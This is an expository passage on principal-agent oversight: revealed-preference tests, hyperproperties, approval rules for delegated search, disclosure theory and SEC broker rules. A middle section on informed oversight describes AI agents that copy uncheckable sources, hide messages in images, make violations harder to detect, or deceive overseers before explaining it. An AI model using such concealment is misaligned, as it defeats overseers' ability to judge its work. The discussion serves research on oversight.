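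Missing observations make the conclusions vaguer. Suppose someone chooses a from {a, b, d, e} and b from {a, b}. Under the attention-filter assumption, she must have noticed d or e in the larger set, because otherwise removing both would not have changed her choice. She therefore prefers a to at least one of them, but the analyst can't tell which.

Missing observations can also make a theory seem to fit when it doesn't. De Clippel and Rozen give an example with six choices:

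| Available | Chosen |
|---|---|
| a, e | e |
| e, f | f |
| a, b, d | d |
| a, d, e | a |
| b, d, e | b |
| b, e, f | e |

Earlier researchers tested only whether a ranking and a pattern of attention could explain the observed choices, and these six choices pass that test. But no choice from the unobserved set {b, d} would fit the theory. Removing d from {a, d, e} changes the choice from a to e, so the person noticed d and prefers a to d. Removing b from {b, e, f} changes the choice from e to f, so she noticed b and prefers e to b.

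Since she chose d from {a, b, d} although she prefers a, she can't have noticed a there. She must therefore notice the same options in {b, d} as in {a, b, d}. By the same reasoning, she didn't notice e in {b, d, e}, so she must also notice the same options in {b, d} as in {b, d, e}. She would then have considered the same options in {a, b, d} and {b, d, e} and made the same choice, but she chose d from the first and b from the second.

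De Clippel and Rozen prove that testing the limited-attention theory correctly is *NP-hard* in general, which means that no known method is fast for every large set of data. Two choices conflict if they differ even though both chosen options were available both times. Testing becomes easy if, for every conflicting pair, the data also show what the person chooses from only the options that were available both times.

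Freer and Nosratabadi measured how much one can learn from these models in practice, using data from an earlier experiment with 113 students at Waseda University in Japan. Each student made 20 choices among payment plans, with between two and eight plans offered each time. The ten plans each paid 2,400 yen (about $16) in instalments over five months. A complete ranking of ten plans settles 45 pairwise comparisons.

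| Assumption about attention | Share of comparisons revealed |
|---|---|
| The student considered every plan on offer | about 63% |
| One of four models of limited attention or shortlisting | at most 2% |
| The same models, with at least two plans always considered | about 20% |

Each share covers only the students whose choices fitted the model in question. The 2% comes to less than one comparison per student.

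The models perform poorly because, in all four, choices reveal a preference only if they are inconsistent in some way, as when the agent switched from A to C. About a third of the students were perfectly consistent, and the models reveal nothing about their preferences, because a student who considered only the chosen plan each time would have made the same choices. For the same reason, an analyst could not infer the preferences of a purchasing agent who hides B every time and always chooses consistently.

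More than 90% of the students fitted the attention-filter model, but simulated people choosing at random fitted it almost as often, so a good fit is weak support for the model. Assuming that people always compare at least two options made the models far more informative and barely reduced the number of students who fitted them. That assumption may be reasonable for students looking at a short list of payment plans. In the company's case, the assumption would rule out in advance one of the explanations the company is trying to test, that the agent looked only at A.

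A record can also look consistent because it contains too few observations. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, give the example of a shopper whose ten grocery purchases contain no apparent mistakes. She may be rational, or ten purchases may be too few to expose her irrationality. They calculate how many purchases would be enough to detect a departure from rationality of a given size with high probability. Their method assumes that small changes in price or income cause only limited changes in what people buy, and that the analyst can put a number on that limit, which they acknowledge may be hard in practice. The analyst also sees the prices and the shopper's budget, and so knows everything she could have bought, whereas a company that sees only its agent's proposals doesn't know what else the agent could have proposed.

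### Comparing one run with another

A spending limit is easier to check than loyalty because an observer can apply it to each run separately, as Schneider's definition of a property requires. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) covers requirements that can't be checked this way. It represents a system by the set T of all runs the system can produce. An ordinary property is a set P of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if every run in T belongs to P. A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable systems, so it can require certain relationships between runs.

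Their main example is *noninterference*, a rule for protecting secrets. It requires that commands from users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users see. To judge a run, an observer has to know whether the system could also produce a matching run without those commands, in which the other users see the same thing. A limit on a website's average response time across all runs is a hyperproperty too, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

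*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) explains that checking requirements about information flow, knowledge and robustness means comparing several runs of a computer system. Researchers have developed methods for doing this.

Clarkson and Schneider write about computer security, so applying their work to loyalty is an inference. A company that asks whether its agent proposed A for the company's sake partly wants to know what she would have proposed if she had been presented with B, or if A had offered her nothing. The record of one run doesn't show this.

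Suppose the agent in the overnight mail example pays $95 for UPS on Monday, when UPS is offering her personal reward points. On Tuesday UPS offers no points, and she pays $75 for the Postal Service. Prices, deadlines and the reliability of the mail are the same on both days. Each payment is within the $100 limit, and a sensible person could defend either choice on its own, but together they suggest that she chose UPS for the points.

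The rule that the agent's private benefits must not affect her choice resembles noninterference, with the benefits in place of the secret commands. For a run t, let w(t) be everything about the options that matters to the principal, and let a(t) be the agent's choice. The rule is then

for all runs t and t′ in T, if w(t) = w(t′), then a(t) = a(t′).

If the agent doesn't choose at random, two runs are enough to show a violation, provided they are alike in everything that matters to the principal, but no number of matching pairs proves that the rule holds for every run.

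Following the rule is also not the same as being loyal. An agent who always picks the courier whose name comes first alphabetically follows the rule without serving anyone's interests. An agent who uses the points only to choose between couriers she thinks are equally good for the principal breaks it, even though she never picks one she thinks is worse. The principal needs to compare runs because it rarely has a truthful record of the options the agent considered and what she believed about each. With such a record, it could judge the loyalty of a single choice.

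Clarkson and Schneider also show why giving an agent discretion can be risky even when every permitted action is harmless. Suppose a program may output 0, 1 or a secret digit that is itself 0 or 1, and nobody can predict which it will do. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A second program always outputs the secret digit. It does only what the first program could have done, but it reveals the secret every time. Narrowing a program's behavior in this way always preserves ordinary properties, but it may not preserve hyperproperties. Similarly, a principal may be happy for an agent to use either courier, but not to choose whichever one rewards her.

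Such comparisons are easier to arrange for an AI agent. A tester could swap the order of the $450 and $425 offers shown to an agent like Riedl and Desai's shopping agent, and then show the offers again without the deal that favoured the more expensive seller. If the agent always takes the offer at the top of the list, it may be giving the other one too little attention. If it takes the $450 offer in either order but switches to the cheaper one once the deal is gone, the deal is the more likely explanation.

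### The informed oversight problem

An overseer who knows every available option can still lack information that the agent has about its own work. Paul Christiano calls this the *informed oversight problem*. He asks how an overseer who rewards an AI system's actions during training can get the system to do the task as well as it can.

Saunders discusses an example of plagiarism in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. An overseer asks an agent to write an original critical analysis using the books in a library, which is so large that the overseer can check only a small fraction of them. If the agent copies from a book that the overseer doesn't check, the essay may look excellent and earn a high reward. The overseer can't tell from the essay where the text came from, although the agent knows.

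*Informed oversight*, a wiki entry (jessicat, 2016), explains that an overseer smarter than the agent may still not have had the particular thoughts that led to the agent's action. For example, suppose an agent fills in only some squares of a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions. The overseer can solve the puzzle, but most solutions it finds won't match the agent's squares, so it can't tell whether those squares belong to any complete solution. Another example is an agent that has to produce a picture of a cat without a hidden message. An overseer that can't detect hidden messages has to give pictures with and without them the same reward.

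The agent in the Sudoku example could prove its case by filling in the remaining squares, which would serve as a certificate. An honest agent in the cat example has no comparable certificate, because it would have to prove that no way of reading the picture reveals a message. The honest writer in the library has a similar difficulty, because proving originality would mean ruling out every book, while a plagiarist can prove the copying by pointing to the one that was copied.

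One remedy is to let the overseer see how the agent arrived at its action. An overseer that could use everything the agent knew could judge the action at least as well as the agent. But jessicat points out that the overseer would then have to understand how the agent's mind is built, and jessicat would prefer a solution that makes only weak assumptions about that. For example, a log of the books the agent opened would help the overseer judge the essay, but not if the agent had memorised passages during earlier training.

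In a simpler problem that jessicat compares to the cat example, the agent has to produce a string of 0s and 1s that a particular formula could not have generated from a short input. The overseer can't check the string because it can't run the formula backwards. One could try rewarding the agent for producing the string by a provably random process, since a random string is very unlikely to match the formula's output. But this doesn't seem to extend to very different tasks. For example, an essay written at random would be useless.

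Saunders proposes to make up for rare detection with large penalties. Suppose the reward for a good essay is 1, and the overseer checks enough books at random to have a 1% chance of finding the one that the agent copied. If the penalty is P, copying earns the agent on average

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × P,

which is negative if P is more than 99. An agent that understands the arrangement will then prefer to write an original essay, as long as that earns more than zero.

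The proposal works only if the overseer has some chance, however small, of detecting copying. An overseer that could not recognise copying even with the copied book in front of it would never impose the penalty. The agent must also understand the penalties accurately, and this may be hard to learn from experience if they are very rare.

Saunders identifies two side effects when the agent is unsure whether its work breaks the rules. First, it may avoid valuable topics. An essay on Shakespeare is more likely than one on an obscure blog post to resemble an existing book by accident, so the agent may choose the blog post even if the overseer would much rather read about Shakespeare. Second, the agent has a reason to work in ways that make any violation harder to detect. Saunders suggests adjusting the penalty to the actual chance of detection, but admits that the overseer would find that chance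 hard to calculate. He thinks a cautious estimate would remove only part of the distortion.

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders tries rewarding the agent for explaining its actions. A simple bonus for explanations may fail, because an agent asked to write an essay loses the reward for a good one if it admits to copying. The agent could then keep quiet, or choose work that is easy to explain over work that is good.

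Saunders therefore has the overseer score each action before reading its explanation, but with the knowledge gained from all earlier explanations. Suppose the agent copies an essay and explains how it did so. It receives a high score for the essay and another for the new information. The overseer can now recognize the trick and gives the next copied essay a lower score. Because the agent's training treats each essay as a separate episode, the agent has no reason to withhold an explanation to protect its future scores.

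This arrangement rewards the first use of every trick, and Saunders lists further problems. The agent earns the full bonus for each type of explanation only once, which makes it harder to train the agent to explain well. It may also learn to deceive the overseer before it learns to explain the deception, and until it does, the overseer would have no way to detect the problem. Some deceptions may have no explanation that helps the overseer recognise similar cases. If the agent can say only "I copied this paragraph from that book", the overseer learns to check that book but gets no better at finding text copied from others.

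## Approval rules for a principal who sees only the proposed option

A company that can never find out which suppliers its agent saw cannot use penalties like the ones Saunders proposes, but it can announce in advance which proposals it will accept. Such an *approval rule* is meant to make a selfish agent propose what a loyal one would, though it doesn't reveal whether the agent is loyal.

### Four rules for the supplier example

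In the supplier example, A is worth 9 to the agent and 10 to the company. B is worth 7 to the agent and 100 to the company, but it is available only 70% of the time. Suppose the agent can make only one proposal, and both sides get nothing if the company refuses it.

If the company accepts anything, a selfish agent always proposes A. If it accepts only B, she proposes B whenever she can, because A would earn her nothing. The company then gets 70 on average, but it gets nothing in the 30% of cases where only A exists.

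It can do better by accepting B always and A with some probability q. When B is available, the agent gets 7 from proposing it and 9q on average from hiding it and proposing A. She gains nothing by hiding B as long as 9q ≤ 7, so the company can set q as high as 7/9. Its average is then

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 7/9 × 10 ≈ 72.3,

compared with 73 from a loyal agent whose proposals it always accepts. Rasmusen's note, *A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*, accepts A half the time, which yields slightly less.

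| Rule | Selfish agent's proposal | Company's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept anything | A | 10 | 9 |
| Accept only B | B if available, otherwise nothing | 70 | 4.9 |
| Accept B always and A half the time | B if available, otherwise A | 71.5 | 6.25 |
| Accept B always and A with probability 7/9 | B if available, otherwise A | 72.3 | 7 |

When the company accepts A with probability exactly 7/9, the agent is indifferent between the two suppliers if both are available, and the calculation assumes that she then proposes B. A company that doesn't want to rely on this assumption can accept A slightly less often, 77% of the time, which lowers its average payoff by only about 0.02.

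The rule's main drawback is that in about 7% of all cases, the company must refuse A when nothing better exists. The refusal must also be final. If the agent could come back with B after a refusal, she would try A first and average about 8.6 instead of 7 when both suppliers were available. The company's average would fall to about 23.

The 7/9 rule is worth having even if the company thinks its agent is probably loyal. If the company accepts any proposal, it gets 73 from a loyal agent and 10 from a selfish one. With the rule, it gets 72.3 from either, so the rule is better on average if the chance that the agent is selfish is more than about 1%.

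### Holmström's delegation problem

The economic theory of approval rules began with Holmström's doctoral thesis in the 1970s. In his *delegation problem*, the principal chooses a set of permitted decisions, and the agent picks one of them after learning facts the principal doesn't know. The principal cannot pay the agent for deciding well.

For example, suppose a manager sets a project's budget. The right budget is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, and only the manager learns what it is. He always wants to spend 10 more than that. If the company's loss rises with the square of the error, the best cap is 90. The manager then overspends by 10 whenever the right budget is below 80, and spends 90 otherwise. The cap is right on average when it applies, because the right budgets between 80 and 100 average 90. If the manager wanted only 5 more, the best cap would be 95.

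Holmström showed that an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's should get more discretion, provided the permitted decisions form a single range. Economists call this the *ally principle*. According to Armstrong and Vickers, later work by Alonso and Matouschek found that the principle can fail when the best set of permitted decisions has gaps.

The manager in this example can choose any budget and knows which one is right. The purchasing agent's private information is instead about which options exist, so her case needs a different model.

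### Armstrong and Vickers's threshold

In Armstrong and Vickers's model of such cases, the agent has a random number of projects. Each is worth u to the agent and v to the principal, and each pair (u, v) is drawn independently from the same distribution. The principal may also give weight α to the agent's payoff, and so value a project at v + αu. It announces which combinations of u and v it will permit, and the agent carries out the permitted project she likes best. The principal sees u and v only for that project.

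The best rule of this kind has a threshold form. The principal accepts a project if and only if

v ≥ r(u),

where the required value r(u) depends on how much the agent gains. To see why, consider all the projects that are worth the same amount u to the agent. She doesn't care which of them the principal permits, so her behaviour depends only on what share of them it permits. For any given share, the principal does best to permit those with the highest v.

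Armstrong and Vickers show that a principal should reject some worthwhile projects if the agent sometimes has a choice. Suppose the principal cares only about v and starts by accepting every project with v above zero. If it then slightly raises the minimum v for projects the agent likes, it loses only projects worth almost nothing to it, while the agent sometimes switches to another permitted project that is worth much more on average. The minimum should rise with u, the agent's payoff, because the more the agent likes a project, the more alternatives that project could be displacing.

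In one of their examples, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and v anywhere between −1 and 1. The number of projects follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, with average μ. The best threshold is then

r(u) = μu / (4 + μu).

If the agent has two projects to choose from on average, the principal should approve a project worth 0.5 to the agent only if it is worth at least 0.2 to the principal. For a project worth 1 to the agent, the minimum is 0.33, and it rises to 0.71 if the agent has ten projects on average. An agent with many options probably has one that is good for the principal, so the principal can insist on it.

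The same reasoning applies to merger control. Suppose a competition authority wants to maximise the total gain to firms and consumers. A firm could make either a merger that raises its profits by 10 and costs consumers 2, or one that raises its profits by 6 and benefits consumers by 5. If the authority approves any merger with a positive total gain, the firm proposes the first, for a total gain of 8. If it approves only mergers that don't harm consumers, the firm has to propose the second, for a total gain of 11. The authority can therefore achieve a larger total gain by applying a test that ignores profits.

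When the first merger is the only one possible, the consumer test makes the authority block a gain of 8. In the uniform example, the consumer test is the best rule for such an authority if firms have four possible mergers on average. If the average is lower, the authority should accept some mergers that harm consumers, and if it is higher, the authority should require a benefit to consumers that increases with the firm's profit.

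### When the agent has to search

Approval rules also affect how hard the agent looks. Under the 7/9 rule, the purchasing agent gets 7 on average whether she proposes A at once or finds B and proposes that. If looking for B takes any effort, she won't look. Suppose the search costs her the equivalent of 1. She will search only if

0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 9q − 1 ≥ 9q,

so the company has to lower A's chance of approval to just under 62%. Its average is then about 71.9. If the search costs her more than 4.9, no value of q will make her look.

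The company has to be stricter here because the agent can propose A without searching. Armstrong and Vickers mention a related result by Szalay, in which the agent wants the same thing as the principal but has to put in effort to learn the facts. Forbidding moderate decisions can leave the agent with a choice between extremes, so it becomes more important to find out which one is right.

The principal may need to be more lenient if the agent has nothing to propose until she searches. In the 2008 version of their paper, Armstrong and Vickers study an agent who looks for projects at a cost and stops when she finds one that is good enough for her and meets the rule. The best threshold is a straight line,

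r(u) = Z − γ(u − U),

where U is what the agent expects from continuing to search, Z is what the principal expects, and γ sets the slope.

Suppose again that u lies between 0 and 1 and v between −1 and 1, that the principal cares only about v, and that neither side minds waiting. If finding each new project lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1, the principal should accept a project with u = 0 only if v is at least about 0.81, and a project with u = 1 only if v is at least 0.49. If finding each one lowers her payoff by 0.3, these minimums fall to 0.44 and −0.52. In the second case the principal accepts some projects that harm it, because the agent's hope of finding a project she likes very much keeps her searching.

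### Half of what direct search would yield

The best threshold can be hard to calculate, and it depends on details that a principal may not know. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, consider an agent that examines n independently drawn options and proposes one. They prove that with a simple rule, accepting any option whose value to it is above a fixed threshold, the principal can always secure at least half of what it would get on average by examining the same n options and choosing the best for itself. This holds however different the agent's interests are.

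The proof uses a *prophet inequality*, which compares a gambler with a prophet. The gambler sees a series of random prizes one at a time, can keep only one, and loses for good any prize he passes up. The prophet can see the future and takes the largest prize. A gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold wins, on average, at least half as much as the prophet.

In delegation, we can order the options from the agent's favourite to her least favourite. She proposes the first one that meets the principal's threshold, which is the option the gambler would take if he saw them in that order.

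A suitable threshold θ is the median value of the best option, so that at least one option passes half the time. (If an option can equal the threshold exactly, the principal may have to choose between accepting and refusing ties.) Let xᵢ be the value of option i to the principal, x* the value of the best option, and (xᵢ − θ)⁺ the amount by which option i exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The argument has three steps:

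1. Half the time some option passes, and the principal then gets at least θ. This contributes θ/2 to its average.
2. If option i passes and no other option does, the agent has to propose it. The chance that no other option passes is at least 1/2, whatever option i is worth, so the amounts above θ contribute at least half the sum of E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺] over all options.
3. The best option cannot exceed θ by more than all the excesses added together, so E[x*] is at most θ plus the sum of E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺]. Half of E[x*] is therefore no more than the total from the first two steps.

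In the supplier example, the median value of the best supplier is 100, so the rule is to accept only B, which yields 70 of the possible 73. The guarantee can't be much higher. Suppose that A is always available and worth 1 to the company, while B is worth 100 but is available only 1% of the time. The company could get 1.99 on average by searching for itself. If the agent prefers A, the company gets an average of 1 whether it accepts both suppliers or only B.

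A principal can often get much more than half the value of direct search. Suppose there are ten suppliers, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the company, and the agent's preferences are unrelated to these values. Direct search would yield about 91 on average. The median threshold is 93. Half the time no supplier meets it, so it yields about 48 on average. A threshold of about 72 yields 83.

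Kleinberg and Kleinberg raise the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if each option's values to the two sides are independent and continuously distributed. If the principal can also see the proposed option's value to the agent, the guarantee approaches 74.5% as n grows. The principal achieves this by setting a higher threshold for options the agent likes more, as in Armstrong and Vickers's model. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (2020) extends the approach to agents who can examine only certain combinations of options.

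The basic result requires the principal to know the distribution of values and the number of options the agent examines, but not the agent's payoffs. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how much effort the agent has made may matter more than knowing what she gains from the proposal. If an agent promises to examine ten suppliers but examines only two, the assumption fails, and the company can't tell from the proposal. They also study options whose feasibility the agent has to pay to check. The guarantee of one half still holds, but the principal has to consider each option's cost and its chance of being feasible.

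### Options that expire

The guarantee also assumes that the agent can see all the options before proposing one. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent who must propose or discard each option before seeing the next, as a financial adviser might have to when investments are open only briefly.

One of their examples has two rounds:

| Round | Probability | Value to agent | Value to principal |
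|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 25% | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 25% | 16 | 4 |

A principal searching for itself would take the option worth 8 if it appeared and otherwise wait for the 4, which yields 5 on average. If it delegates and would accept the option worth 16 to the agent, the agent always waits for the second round, because a 25% chance of 16 is better than a certain 3. The principal then gets at most 4. Its best rule is to accept only the option worth 8 and the second-round option worth 2 to the agent, which yields 4.25 on average. Under this rule, the principal must refuse one option worth 4 to it and accept another worth the same, so it can't use the rule without seeing the agent's payoffs.

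With n rounds, the principal's guaranteed share of what direct search would yield can fall from one half to the order of 1/n. The principal can always secure a 1/n share by accepting proposals only in the round with the highest average value. The worst cases occur only when the agent's possible payoffs differ so enormously that the agent will pass up a good option now for even a small chance of a larger payoff later. Braun and colleagues prove better guarantees when the agent's payoffs vary less or the two sides' interests are closer.

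### What the principal can verify

All these rules assume that the principal can confirm what a proposed option is worth. A company may be able to check a supplier's prices, but the value of a new machine or a medical treatment may depend on facts that only the agent knows.

Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024), in *Simple Delegated Choice*, consider a principal who knows the agent's bias for or against each option but can't check the value of the one chosen. The principal can only decide beforehand which options to permit. For example, a health service may know that doctors earn more from expensive treatments but not which treatment suits a particular patient. A simple rule is to forbid every option whose bias exceeds some limit, which in this example is a price cap. If the options' values are independent, the best such limit yields at least a third of what the principal would get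 from the best possible list of permitted options.

However, even the best list can be far worse for the principal than choosing directly. Suppose there are 100 options, each with a 1% chance of being worth about 1 to the principal and otherwise worth nothing. The agent's biases are so strong that she always takes the highest-numbered option on the list. The principal gets about 0.01 from any list, but would get about 0.63 by choosing directly. If the principal could verify values, it could accept only an option worth about 1 and get the full 0.63.

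Partial evidence can also help. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Project selection with partially verifiable information*, show that if an agent can lie freely about similar projects, no rule does better on average than picking one at random. They then assume the agent can understate a project's profit but not overstate it, just as a hiring committee can leave out a candidate's programming certificates but can't forge them. With two projects, the best rule always allows one of them and allows the other only if its reported profit meets a cutoff. If the agent's payoffs are unrelated to the profits, the cutoff is the average profit.

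A principal may also be able to pay to inspect proposals, as in *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025).

### Rules without probabilities

A principal facing an unfamiliar decision may have no idea how likely the options are. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, Guo and Shmaya (2023) look for rules that limit the principal's worst-case *regret*, which is the value to the principal of the best available option minus what the principal gets on average under the rule. They scale both sides' payoffs to a maximum of 1.

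If the agent can propose only one option, the best rule has two tiers. Let m be the least that any option can be worth to the agent, and suppose that options can be worth as little as 0 to the principal. The principal always accepts an option worth at least 1 − R to it, where

R = (1 − m) / (2 − m)

is the largest regret it can suffer. It accepts any other option with probability m/u, where u is the option's value to the agent. Every lower-tier proposal is therefore worth m to her on average, so she gains nothing by hiding one lower-tier option to propose another. She also has no reason to propose a lower-tier option if she has an upper-tier one.

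The 7/9 rule is an instance of this. With the payoffs rescaled, the upper tier in the supplier example starts at about 82, so B is in it and A is not. The least an option can be worth to the agent is 7, so the company accepts A with probability 7/9. The company can calculate this probability without knowing that B is available 70% of the time.

The hardest case is m = 0. Suppose the agent proposes an option worth 1 to her and 0.5 to the principal. If the principal accepts it, she may be hiding another option worth 0 to her and 1 to the principal, in which case his regret is 0.5. If he refuses it, it may have been the only option, and his regret is again 0.5. Accepting it only occasionally doesn't stop her from hiding the other option, because any chance of getting 1 is better for her than a certain 0.

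Letting the agent propose both options halves the principal's worst-case regret. If the agent proposes only her favourite, the principal accepts it with probability 1/2. If she proposes both, the principal picks one at random with equal probability. She gets 0.5 on average either way, so she loses nothing by revealing the second option. The principal's regret is 0.25 whether only the agent's favourite exists or both options do.

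More generally, under the rule, an agent who proposes several options gets the same average payoff as she would from proposing only the most rewarding of them. Among the lotteries that give her this payoff, the principal chooses the one that is best for itself. Allowing more than two proposals doesn't reduce the worst-case regret further. The agent can propose the option that would earn her the most on its own and the one that is best for the principal, which gives the principal a better fallback than refusal. A third option can still raise the principal's payoff in particular cases.

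Guo and Shmaya's formulas give these figures when options can be worth as little as 0 to the principal:

| Least an option can be worth to the agent | Worst-case regret, one proposal | Worst-case regret, two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The improvement requires both lotteries and multiple proposals. If the principal can't randomise, its worst-case regret is 0.5 no matter how many options the agent may propose.

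These guarantees limit the principal's absolute loss, while Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee a share of the possible value. When m = 0 and the agent can make only one proposal, a principal whose best available option is worth 0.4 may refuse it and lose all of the possible value, yet have a regret of only 0.4. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) note in their reading list, *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, that with a single agent no rule made without probabilities can guarantee a fixed share of what direct search would yield. They describe work showing that competition can make such a guarantee possible when several similar agents know one another's options and only the one whose proposal wins gets anything.

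*Delegation without Priors* (2026) applies worst-case regret to a problem closer to Holmström's. In its model, the principal randomly selects a set of permitted actions that always includes a low default, and the agent then chooses any action from that set.

### Keeping to the rule

A principal who announces one of these rules will later be tempted to break it. If the 7/9 rule is working, the agent proposes A only when B is unavailable, so the company loses a contract worth 10 whenever it refuses A. But if the agent expects the company to give in, she will propose A every time, and the company's average will be 10 again.

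Letting the agent propose several options requires even more commitment, because the lottery may select an option that is worse for the principal than another proposed option. Guo and Shmaya show that a principal who can commit to refusing everything, but not to choosing the worse of two proposals, does no better with several proposals than with one.

Armstrong and Vickers find it hard to imagine a principal committing to a random rule in practice. Guo and Shmaya reply with a hypothetical case from Marc Ross's 1986 survey of twelve large manufacturers. An employee knows several ways to cut a heater's energy costs but can advocate only one. His division can approve projects under $1 million, while larger ones go to a corporate committee and need enthusiastic support from several managers. He has seen that cost-cutting projects rarely get that support, so he proposes a small one. The company's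 procedures give the larger project a lower chance of approval, even though the company never draws lots.

Employees can learn these chances by watching what happens to other people's proposals, even very different ones. A company can therefore build a reputation for keeping to its rule without enough similar cases to estimate which options are likely to exist. This fits the model only roughly, though, because the managers' support presumably also depends on how good a project is.

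### Knowing what the agent wants

The 7/9 rule relies on the company knowing what each supplier is worth to the agent. If B is worth only 6 to her, she prefers a 7/9 chance of getting 9 from A, so she hides B. The company's average then drops to 7.8, which is worse than with no rule. Accepting A only half the time is safer, because it works as long as B is worth at least 4.5 to her. This lowers the company's average by only about 0.8, so a company that is unsure of its agent's interests should accept A less than 7/9 of the time. Accepting only B requires even less knowledge, since it works as long as B is worth anything to her.

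The calculation also assumes that a rule doesn't change how the agent feels about the job. Armstrong and Vickers cite an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld in which restricting agents' choices could demotivate them, an effect their model leaves out. In the calculation, imposing the 7/9 rule on a loyal agent leaves the company 0.7 worse off on average. The loss could be much larger if she takes the rule as a sign of distrust and stops looking for B.

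## Putting the considered options on record

An approval rule can lead a selfish agent to propose supplier B, but the company still doesn't learn which suppliers she saw. It can ask her to show every offer she received, but if she shows only A, the company has to decide what her silence about B means.

### When silence is informative

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, explained why silence can reveal as much as a statement. Suppose every seller of a used machine has tested it, with results spread evenly between 0 and 100. Sellers can show buyers the result or withhold it, but they can't fake it, and buyers know that every seller has one. If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would expect 50 on average, so any seller with a result above 50 would show it. Buyers would then expect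 only 25 from the remaining quiet sellers, and those with more than 25 would show theirs too. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only a seller with a result of 0 has nothing to gain by showing it. Buyers can therefore assume the worst about anyone who keeps quiet.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, found that unravelling stops early if some sellers may have no information to disclose. Let p be the share of sellers who have tested their machines. A quiet seller may be hiding a poor result or may simply not have one. In equilibrium, sellers hide every result below

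t = 100 × (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p,

which is also the average quality that buyers expect from a quiet seller. If half the sellers have tested their machines, those with results below about 41 keep quiet. If 90% have, only those below about 24 do.

For the purchasing agent, hiding a good option works the same way as hiding a bad result. Hiding B gives her away if the company knows that B exists. Otherwise, she can pass for an agent who found only A.

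Suppose half of all agents are loyal and half are disloyal, and all are diligent, so they always find B when it is available. A loyal agent shows only A when B is unavailable, which happens 30% of the time. A disloyal agent shows only A every time. The chance that an agent who shows only A is disloyal is therefore

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.5 / 0.65 ≈ 77%.

If the company knew that B was available, the chance that the agent is disloyal would be 100%, because every loyal agent would have shown B. Without that knowledge, the chance that the agent hid B on this occasion is only 0.35 / 0.65, or about 54%, because a disloyal agent sometimes has no option B to hide.

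The 100% figure depends on every agent being diligent. Suppose 40% are loyal and diligent, 40% are disloyal, and 20% are careless and never look for B. An agent who shows only A then has about a 56% chance of being disloyal. Knowing that B was available raises this only to 67%, because careless agents also show only A.

A company can therefore learn more from an agent's silence if it first finds out which suppliers were in the market. It can also have her sign a statement of where she looked and which offers she received. An agent who hides B then has to lie in writing, and the company can prove the lie if B later produces the quote it sent her. She may still pad the list with suppliers worse than A to make her choice look careful. Padding is harder to get away with if someone who knows the market reads the list.

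### Brokers and "reasonably available alternatives"

US brokers often earn more from some investments than from others, and few of their customers know what else the broker could have recommended. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, adopted Regulation Best Interest in 2019 to deal with these conflicts of interest. *Regulation best interest*, the text of the rule in the federal government's online eCFR as of August 2026, requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation. They must use reasonable diligence, care and skill, and not put their own interests first.

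The SEC's commentary on the rule, though not the rule itself, says that brokers should generally consider "reasonably available alternatives" before recommending anything. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* of April 2023 adds that they should do this early, before they decide what to recommend. A broker who compares only different versions of the same fund has probably not done enough. Brokers at firms with a huge range of products don't have to evaluate every one. A limited range doesn't justify a poor recommendation, and if none of the available products is in the customer's best interest, the broker must not recommend any of them.

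Brokers have to consider alternatives, but they don't have to write them down. The SEC's record-keeping rules cover certain information that brokers collect from customers or give to them. In a bulletin that has no legal force, SEC staff note that a firm may struggle to show that it complied if it doesn't document the basis for some recommendations, particularly when the firm has a conflict of interest or the recommendation seems at odds with the customer's goals.

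A firm's own supervisors check its brokers' work first. Examiners from the SEC, the states and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, then check the firms. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *SEC Division Of Examinations Announces 2026 Exam Priorities* (2025) that the SEC has renewed its focus on the regulation.

Regulators have an advantage over the company in the supplier example, because they can find out which investments were on the market. The SEC staff cite a 2022 settlement with O.N. Investment Management, an investment adviser subject to a similar duty. The firm had bought its clients money market funds that generally earned it or its affiliate a share of the revenue, without considering readily available funds with lower fees. The SEC did not have to rely on the firm's word to establish that cheaper funds existed.

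Early evidence on the regulation was discouraging. The association of state securities regulators studied 443 firms and concluded that many still put their own financial interests ahead of their customers' (NASAA, 2021). According to InvestmentNews' *State regulators* (2021), 65% of the firms did not discuss lower-cost or lower-risk products with customers. Firms had also increased their offerings of complex, costly and risky products by 11% since the regulation took effect.

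NASAA (2023) found that firms had improved their procedures but still needed to do more to consider alternatives. Carlton Fields' *NASAA Report on BD Compliance With Reg BI* quotes its finding that some firms used cost-comparison tools but were "still ignoring common lower-cost and lower-risk products". These comparisons are of little use if the broker chooses which products to include.

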